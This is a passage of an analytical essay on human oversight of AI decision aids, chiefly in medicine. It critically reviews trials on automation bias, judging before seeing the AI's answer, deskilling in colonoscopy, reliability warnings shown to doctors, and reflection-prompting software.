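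People also need someone to hear their objections. An applicant whose income fell during parental leave can explain this to an officer, who can ask for new payslips the software never requested. Such cases barely affect average accuracy if they are rare. A bank that keeps officers for this purpose should measure directly how well they handle objections, by submitting test complaints with known merits and counting how many sound and how many unsound ones change the decision. It could also move the officers from approving every loan to hearing appeals, although that helps only applicants who know they can appeal.

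Someone should also take responsibility for a refusal, and a person can do so in a way that software can't. This is a reason to keep people involved even where they don't improve accuracy, but it doesn't justify keeping an officer only to sign. If she can't recognise the software's mistakes, responsibility for them belongs with whoever chose the software, set its threshold and decided that her review was sufficient.

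## Doctors who judge heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer

When a loan officer records her own judgement before seeing the software's score, the bank gets an unassisted baseline. Recording it first might also improve her review. People who see an AI's answer first tend to start from it and look for reasons to agree, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has already committed to an answer can compare the AI's answer with their own. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. A trial published in November 2026 tested it on doctors and medical students, using an AI that got steadily worse.

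### Early evidence from a meal-planning task

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from hasty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Its older forms include checklists, a required pause before a diagnosis, and asking the doctor to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely think through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead rely on the AI according to their general impression of how good it is.

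Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

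- The advice appeared only if the participant clicked a button to ask for it.
- The participant decided first, then saw the advice and could change the decision.
- The participant had to wait 30 seconds for the advice.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs did so 48% and 27% of the time. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

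Overall accuracy was about the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that people using the forcing designs were slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. The designs may have reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across all the designs, participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could end up with the one whose users catch the fewest errors. The benefit of forcing also varied with how much people enjoy mentally demanding tasks. Among those who do, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference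 that could be due to chance.

Only the second of the three designs asks people to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so their experiment supports cognitive forcing in general more than it supports judging first in particular.

### An AI that stops working

Schlicker and colleagues tested the judge-first approach on 48 people with medical training: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors (who are licensed but still work under supervision) and 11 more experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified them as normal or abnormal. They saw two visualisations of each sound on a screen and could replay the recording as often as they liked.

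The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers by hand. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visualisation of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

Half the participants, the AI-first group, saw the AI's answer just before they heard each sound. The other half, the AI-second group, listened to the sound, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer, could listen again, and gave a final answer. Everyone rated their trust in the AI after every fifth sound.

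Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI-second group gave a first answer before seeing the AI's answer, and these first answers did not get significantly worse, so the sounds had not become harder. People with the AI did worse than the AI alone in the first block and worse than unaided people in the later blocks, so their oversight failed at least one of the two success criteria in every block.

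Judging first did not help. The two groups were about equally accurate over the whole experiment. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in that block was an agreement with the AI, and the group that judged first agreed with it on almost half of the sounds.

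These results do not establish that judging first does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but scores within each group varied widely. With 24 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block runs from about −2 to 27 points. Judging first may or may not have done harm in that block, but a substantial benefit is unlikely.

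Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. Judging first again gave no advantage, since eight of the 18 were in the AI-second group and ten in the AI-first group.

### Why a first judgement was not enough

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. In the AI-second group, confidence in the first answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers think the advertised 96% accuracy may have led people to overestimate the system and blame themselves when they disagreed with it.

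They call this explanation tentative, and it rests on when the ratings fell more than on how far. Between the first and last blocks, confidence in the final answers dropped from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, almost exactly as much as trust did. Still, the explanation fits the arithmetic of the situation. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the chances are:

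AI right and doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192

Doctor right and AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

So she should expect the AI to be right in 0.192 / 0.224, or about 86%, of their disagreements. Given what the researchers told her, changing her answer is reasonable. Recording a judgement first may protect her from anchoring, but it doesn't correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy.

The disagreements could correct that belief. If the AI were 96% accurate, she would disagree with it on about two sounds in ten. In the last block she would disagree every time she was right, or on about eight in ten. An AI that was still 96% accurate would produce eight or more disagreements in ten less than once in 5,000 times. People evidently find this hard to notice while they concentrate on one sound after another, but a hospital that has its doctors judge first could use software to compare their first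 answers with the AI's and raise an alarm when disagreements jump. Partial failures would take longer to detect. An AI that had dropped to 50% accuracy would disagree with her on about five sounds in ten, which would also happen about one time in 20 with an AI that was working normally. Such an alarm is a better argument for judging first than any effect the trial found on the doctors, though the trial didn't test one.

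Every participant in the trial went through the blocks in the same order, so some of the apparent effects of the failing AI may come from tiredness or practice. The AI's accuracy collapsed over 40 sounds, whereas a real system might fail more subtly or fluctuate. The mismatched images and the drop to 0% both came in the last block, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants worked in a quiet room with no patient and very little clinical information. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice. But a doctor with a patient would also have other evidence to check the AI's answer against.

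### When the AI is usually right

Two other medical studies varied the order of human and AI judgement, and their results seem to conflict. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. A version of GPT-4 with custom instructions analysed each case either before or after the doctor did. It could then set out where the two analyses agreed and differed, and discuss them with the doctor. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

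Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who worked through the case first scored 82%. The second group had scored 75% using ordinary references and search engines before they consulted the AI. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

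Part of the reason may be a flaw in how the tool had doctors judge first. Doctors in that group had to paste their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's input. So these doctors got a less independent second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by storing the doctor's answer separately and sending the AI only the case.

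The other study appears to favour judging first. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. In a separate task, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. One group answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and again afterwards. The other answered with the suggestion visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, seeing the AI's suggestion first made even doctors more deferential.

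The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy among doctors or the public. It did change the proportion of people whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential, meaning that they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Among doctors who received explanations written by a language model, this proportion was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. The researchers call this clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a variant in which the AI would then point out other conditions to consider.

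"Clear evidence" is too strong, because the experiment divided 153 doctors among eight versions of the system, or about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Among the public, the corresponding rise was 8.4 points and not statistically significant. The label "deferential" also covers people who couldn't work out the diagnosis themselves. Unaided, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and each doctor saw two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. If those cases were typical, about three-quarters of doctors would have got them all wrong even if they had ignored the AI. This applies equally to both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes deference look more common than it was.

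It is also not clear that deferring to the AI was the doctors' main problem. With its help, their first-choice accuracy rose to about 33%, far below the AI's 79%, and most of them would have scored higher on these photographs by copying its answers.

| Study | Task | Accuracy of the AI alone | What judging first changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Find the main source of carbohydrates in a meal | 75% | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, with no overall gain (three forcing designs together) |
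| Schlicker and colleagues | Classify a heart sound as normal or abnormal | 90%, falling to 0% | No gain, and 52% against 65% in the last block |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnose a written case and plan next steps | 87–90% of available points | No significant difference overall, but a lower score on diagnosis and next steps |
| Xu and colleagues | Name a skin disease from a photograph | About 79% | Same final accuracy, with fewer deferential doctors |

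Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study measured. If the AI is better than the doctor, even uncritical agreement with it raises her average score. Showing the AI's answer first therefore looked good to Everett and colleagues, who measured the score, but risky to Xu and colleagues, who also measured deference. Neither study tested what happens when the AI breaks down, which is when deference does the most harm. Everett and colleagues' results give some idea of the risk when the AI is working normally. Among doctors who judged first, consulting the AI lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

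This doesn't explain why forcing helped people resist wrong advice about meals but not about heart sounds. One likely reason is that the meal AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who looked carefully could see that it had missed, for example, the rice. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", so a doctor who disagreed had nothing to inspect except the same recording. If this is right, judging first works best when users can check the AI's reasons against the evidence, and a hospital that adopts it for a system that gives only a verdict should expect little benefit. No study has yet tested this by changing how easily users can check the advice while keeping the rest of the task the same.

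### Whether judging first preserves skill

Judging first might still be worthwhile if it stops doctors losing the ability to work without AI. The main evidence that they lose it is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the clinical study behind the figure in the *International AI Safety Report*. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the live video, and used it only on some days. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

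The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

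Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But their study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection considerably, as Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

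The results with the AI switched on raise another doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, although this drop could be chance. If the AI helps, as many randomised trials have found, either the doctors had lost more skill than it could make up for, or something about the patients or the busier clinics had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

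A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but the difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Six of the 13 doctors did worse afterwards, five did better and two stayed the same.

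The Norwegian trial did not directly replicate the Polish study, because it counted polyps instead of adenomas and measured doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, still counted the Polish study as the only direct evidence of skill loss and called it an early signal.

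Budzyń and colleagues and Schlicker and colleagues both mention cognitive forcing as a possible way to preserve skill, but neither group tested it. The idea is that a doctor who makes her own diagnosis every time keeps practising. But the doctors in the Polish study were still doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. If the AI did lower their performance, regular practice did not prevent it, and the cause was probably a change in their habits of attention rather than forgotten technique.

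Judging first could even make a doctor careless, since she knows that the AI will check her answer. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. In the heart-sound trial, first answers stayed accurate for 40 sounds, but carelessness would take far longer to develop.

Judging first also takes more time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to cases that otherwise took more than ten minutes, which is a modest increase. It would add much more time in colonoscopy, because the AI marks the video as the doctor moves the instrument. To judge first, she would have to inspect the bowel once without the AI and then again with it.

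A hospital that asks doctors to judge first to protect their skills should therefore test whether this works. The doctors' first answers are a convenient record, but doctors give them expecting the AI's help. The hospital would do better to give the same doctors past cases with known diagnoses a few times a year, tell them that no AI answer will follow, and compare their results with those from before the AI was introduced.

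## Doctors who are warned when a chatbot's diagnosis may be wrong

A doctor who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer must still notice for herself when the AI is wrong. A hospital could also train its doctors to expect mistakes, or it could flag the answers most likely to contain one. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues in Pakistan have run randomised trials relevant to both ideas. The trials used ChatGPT, which explains its diagnoses in fluent prose. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such prose can convey more confidence than the diagnosis deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly.

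### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first trial, in which 44 doctors took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult or ignore a ChatGPT (GPT-4o) recommendation for each one. *NEJM AI* published the trial, according to *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk (Qazi, 2026).

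The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to 22 of the doctors, and gave the other 22 only error-free recommendations. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from scored each answer on its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

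These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the gap among those who did was probably larger.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but some of it must have another cause. The doctors with error-free advice had good advice on six cases, and the others had it on only three. A doctor who spotted and rejected every planted error would still have had no help with the three cases that contained them. They write in their summary that accuracy fell relative to "unassisted physicians", but the comparison group had ChatGPT too. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no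 advice.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial of 60 doctors by the same group, reported a 27.5-point gain in diagnostic accuracy. If good advice helps that much per case, withdrawing it from half the cases would lower accuracy by almost 14 points, which is the whole gap. The match may be a coincidence, because the doctors and cases were different. Some doctors in the later trial were probably misled, but the 14 points can't be read as a measure of automation bias alone.

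Neither trial measured the effect of the training. Qazi's summary attributes the 27.5-point gain to training in AI use, but all 60 doctors in that trial had been trained, so the gain can't be the effect of training alone. The trial with planted errors had no untrained group either. It is good evidence that a 20-hour course doesn't reliably protect doctors from wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether the course helped a little or not at all.

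Medical experience seems to give doctors partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A doctor who has learned in a course that chatbots make mistakes still needs medical knowledge to find the mistake in a particular recommendation.

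### A traffic light for each answer

The second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026), added a warning at the moment of decision. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. This time both groups had the same flawed advice, but the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a numerical reliability rating with a red, orange or green light. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

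The registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers produced the light. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

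Averaging the confidence ratings can hide a disagreement between the models. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90% and the three models' ratings are 100%, 100% and 75%. The average is 91.7%, so the light is orange. It would turn red only if the third rating fell below 70%. A hospital could instead set the light by the lowest of the three ratings, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

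This comparison is cleaner than the first trial's because both groups had the same advice, so the difference can't come from one group having lost good advice. But the 7.6 points average flawed and sound cases together. The light may have helped doctors reject bad recommendations, or made them more willing to accept good ones they would otherwise have doubted. Both effects are useful, but the researchers set out to achieve only the first.

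The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, since every doctor in the treatment group saw both. A larger trial could, with four groups that saw the benchmark accuracy alone, the light alone, both or neither. A fifth group, whose lights changed colour at random, would also be worth adding. If those doctors improved as well, the light would be working as a reminder to pay attention, and the three models' opinions would be contributing nothing.

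### Relying on a second automated opinion

A doctor who uses the light relies on a second automated system to decide when to doubt the first. This may be a reasonable way to use limited attention. But a green light gives her a reason not to check the diagnosis, which makes errors of omission more likely, and she may already be reluctant to override an AI because of the malpractice risk. When the light is green, the outcome may depend less on her judgement than it would without the light.

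How much that matters depends on whether the models fail on the same cases. Suppose each of the three models misses one wrong recommendation in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss a given wrong recommendation 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail on the same cases, the figure is 20%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between. In this trial, one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was also the model under review, which makes a shared error more likely.

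The trial probably overstates how often the light would turn red when it should, because the researchers planted the errors. No model had reached them by its own reasoning, so a rater could disagree without contradicting the answer it would have given itself. In a hospital, the errors would be ones ChatGPT had actually made, and GPT-5.1 would often give them high confidence ratings for the same reasons that ChatGPT made them. A better test would collect real mistakes from the chatbot and check how many the raters catch.

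Confidence ratings also depend on how well the models recognise their own uncertainty. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on a radiology test that rewards confident right answers, penalises confident wrong ones and gives zero for admitting ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 led on reliable answers. A hospital that picked its raters by accuracy alone could therefore miss the more reliable ones.

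Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would tolerate. If the light turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of red lights in the trial would be justified. With the same light and a chatbot that is wrong one time in 20, the light would turn red for 40 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones in every 1,000, so only about 30% of red lights would be justified. Doctors who keep checking red-lit recommendations and finding nothing wrong may well stop checking them.

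Both trials also used written cases, as have most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In a written case, somebody has already gathered the relevant findings. During a consultation the doctor is still choosing what to ask and examine, so a wrong suggestion could steer her away from the evidence that would show it was wrong.

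### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

An experiment outside medicine did separate two cues much like the ones in Qazi and colleagues' trial. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 American adults to judge from a short profile whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups got advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. The first group saw only the advice, and the second was also told that the AI was 80% accurate. The third saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth saw an estimate of how often the AI had been right about similar people. The researchers made that estimate with a second model, which they had trained on the first one's mistakes.

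The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose four of these cases because the confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were low, as they should be, and the other four because both were misleadingly high. The last two columns of the table give the odds that participants followed the wrong advice, relative to those who saw the advice alone.

| What participants saw | Average accuracy | Odds of following wrong advice, signal rightly low | Odds of following wrong advice, signal misleadingly high |
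|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Advice and the AI's confidence in this case | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Advice and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Telling people the overall accuracy did not significantly improve their decisions. They followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. A single number can't help anyone decide which fifth of the advice to reject. This makes it more likely that the effect in Qazi and colleagues' trial came mainly from the traffic light rather than the benchmark figure.

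Both signals for single cases raised accuracy by a few points over people without AI, mainly because they roughly doubled the odds that people followed the AI when it was right. When it was wrong, neither signal significantly reduced the odds that people followed it, because the harm from false reassurance largely offset the benefit of justified warnings. If doctors respond in the same way, a hospital that installs a traffic light could see average scores rise while its doctors catch hardly any more of the chatbot's errors.

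*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) applies these results to doctors. It recommends showing them how the AI performed on similar past cases, and calls this especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The data don't support that. In those cases, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar people were more likely to follow the wrong advice than people who saw no signal. They did somewhat better than people who saw the confidence score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and their overall accuracy was a point lower. A record of similar cases hasn't been shown to work better than a plain confidence score, though it may still suit a hospital, which can check the record against its own patients.

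Participants in another experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), solved 24.6% of a set of visual puzzles unaided and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI's answer. Adding signals of this kind (the AI's predicted probabilities, explanations or heatmaps) made no significant difference. Perhaps the puzzles were too hard. A warning gives someone a reason to look again, but if she can't solve the puzzle herself, she has no better answer to use instead. The same would apply to a family doctor who sees a red light beside the diagnosis of a rare disease.

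### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Wang and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust an AI through exposure more than through explanation. Participants in the income experiment learned the right answer after every decision. Doctors often get slower and less complete feedback, but they might eventually notice if their patients' recoveries didn't match the AI's predictions.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) reports two experiments with 223 people who reported working as doctors. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked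 no better in one group than in the other.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, because that was the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest. The average participant withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive, six or seven of whom would have recovered only with it.

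The drug in the second experiment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The 118 participants still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

The first experiment shows how a wrong label can appear to come true. Because participants treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. Anyone who compared only the two groups' overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the mistake, a participant had to compare the groups separately for treated and untreated patients. But the average participant left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much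 from.

The participants had some reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the system. The researchers acknowledge that trusting an established classification is often sensible in medicine, and they advise caution in applying the results to real clinics. The effect may not be specific to AI. In an earlier study, they found the same pattern among ordinary internet users with labels not attributed to an AI. Participants' attitudes to AI did not detectably affect how they treated patients in the first experiment, so choosing sceptical doctors as reviewers might not help.

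Unlike an individual doctor, a hospital can pool the records of many doctors and compare patients who received the same treatment under different labels. But if its doctors almost always follow the AI, the records will contain too few exceptions for this comparison. The hospital would then need a trial that assigns treatment regardless of the label, ideally before doctors start using the system.

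## Decision aids that question the user instead of recommending

A red light beside a diagnosis gives a doctor a reason to look again but doesn't show her where to look. A question about the case can be more specific, for instance by pointing out that the patient has no fever. In 2022, Cornelissen, Haselager and colleagues built a prototype "reflection machine", a program that responds to a person's decision with such a question and proposes no decision itself. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary decision support as thinking "for" the doctor and a reflection machine as thinking "against" her. Other researchers have replaced the recommendation with the evidence for and against each option.

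### How the program picks a question

The reflection machine prototype works alongside a decision support system, which recommends an answer. After the user decides, the reflection machine asks one question, and the user then keeps or changes the decision. Cornelissen and colleagues wrote four multiple-choice cases for the prototype, two medical and two legal. In one, the user had to say whether a patient's weight loss came from colon cancer, depression, an overactive thyroid or type 2 diabetes.

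To find a question, the program uses a table of how strongly each possible answer goes with each feature of a case. Take a doctor who decides that a child's stomach ache comes from winter flu. Flu usually brings fever, so the table might give it 0.9 for fever. If the notes record that the child has no fever, the case might score −0.9 on the same feature. The mismatch is then 1.8 out of a possible 2. The program adds up the mismatches and calculates its confidence in the doctor's answer:

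confidence = 1 − total mismatch / (2 × number of features compared)

It adjusts this figure for each feature so that the worst mismatches score lowest, then asks whether the doctor considered the lowest-scoring feature. If no feature scores below 25%, the chance of guessing right among four answers, it asks only "Are you sure?"

The program can compare the doctor's answer with the facts of the case, as here, or with the decision support system's recommendation. Comparing it with the recommendation has a serious flaw, because if the doctor accepted the recommendation, the two answers are identical and the program has nothing specific to ask. Only a doctor who overrode the system gets a pointed question, so this version does nothing about automation bias and discourages overrides.

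Comparing the user's answer with the facts avoids this problem. It produced scores below the threshold about nine times in ten, while comparing the answer with the recommendation did so one time in five. But each case description included symptoms of all four possible answers, so some symptoms would fit badly with any answer the user chose. A program that objects to almost every answer can't help a doctor tell good decisions from bad ones. Cornelissen and colleagues also filled much of the table with random numbers, and their cases had no right answers. Their tests show that software can generate varied questions from little data, but not that the questions are useful.

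Ideally, the program would interrupt only when the user seems to have given a recommendation little thought, for example when they accept it very quickly, but the prototype responded to every decision. Cornelissen and colleagues expected the program to increase meaningful human control because users would have to engage with the reasons for and against their decisions, much as the tracking condition requires. They cared more about this involvement than about accuracy. A pilot with 20 people found no clear trend in their sense of agency, but it was too small to be conclusive.

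### A patient with back pain

Haselager and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for over a year. The pain got worse after 500 metres of walking and spread to both legs, but the leg pain went away with rest. Walking downhill was harder than walking uphill. A decision tool based on patients' questionnaires estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a physical and psychological pain programme instead. His pain persisted, and a physiotherapist there thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal that holds the spinal nerves. An MRI scan confirmed it. Three months after an operation he had no symptoms.

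Haselager and colleagues suggest basing questions on the weakest evidence for the chosen option, the strongest evidence for the alternative, or missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. Here the strongest evidence for surgery was the leg pain that came with walking and eased with rest, and the missing evidence was a scan. So when the surgeon chose the pain programme, a reflection machine might have asked, "Could a narrowed spinal canal explain the leg pain?"

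If she had not thought of stenosis, she could order the scan and spare the patient months of pain. If a recent scan had already ruled it out, she could note that and keep her decision, now based on more than the 28%. But the software would also accept the answer "considered," so she could type that and call in the next patient without considering stenosis.

This example makes the idea look good because Haselager and colleagues chose it knowing the diagnosis. Real questions have been less pointed. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) list what such questions might address, including the doctor's own assumptions and the point at which the software's recommendation would change. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues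 (2026) added five questions to a replica of a back-pain tool in clinical use. The questions concerned the patient's age, earlier operations, the doctor's confidence, whether the prediction had changed her mind, and whether the patient could come to expect a recovery. None mentioned leg pain or stenosis. A program that draws its questions from the data behind a recommendation will tend to overlook the same things the recommendation did.

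Six spine experts who tried this prototype thought the questions would not particularly help them, because they already routinely considered earlier operations and thought age mattered less. They saw more use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or as a way for novices to learn how the tool works. For example, the tool gives a lot of weight to an earlier operation, even though one from 20 years ago may hardly matter. These opinions came from interviews, and Fischer and colleagues did not measure whether the questions changed anyone's decisions.

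### Epistemic friction and defeaters

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, think the questions could be worth asking even if they make the surgeon slower and no more accurate. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls for "epistemic friction", meaning design features that make people deliberate before they act on automated advice. The philosophers are most concerned about people who see that the evidence contradicts the advice and follow the advice anyway. They call this strong automation bias, and distinguish it from the negligence of someone who never looks at the evidence.

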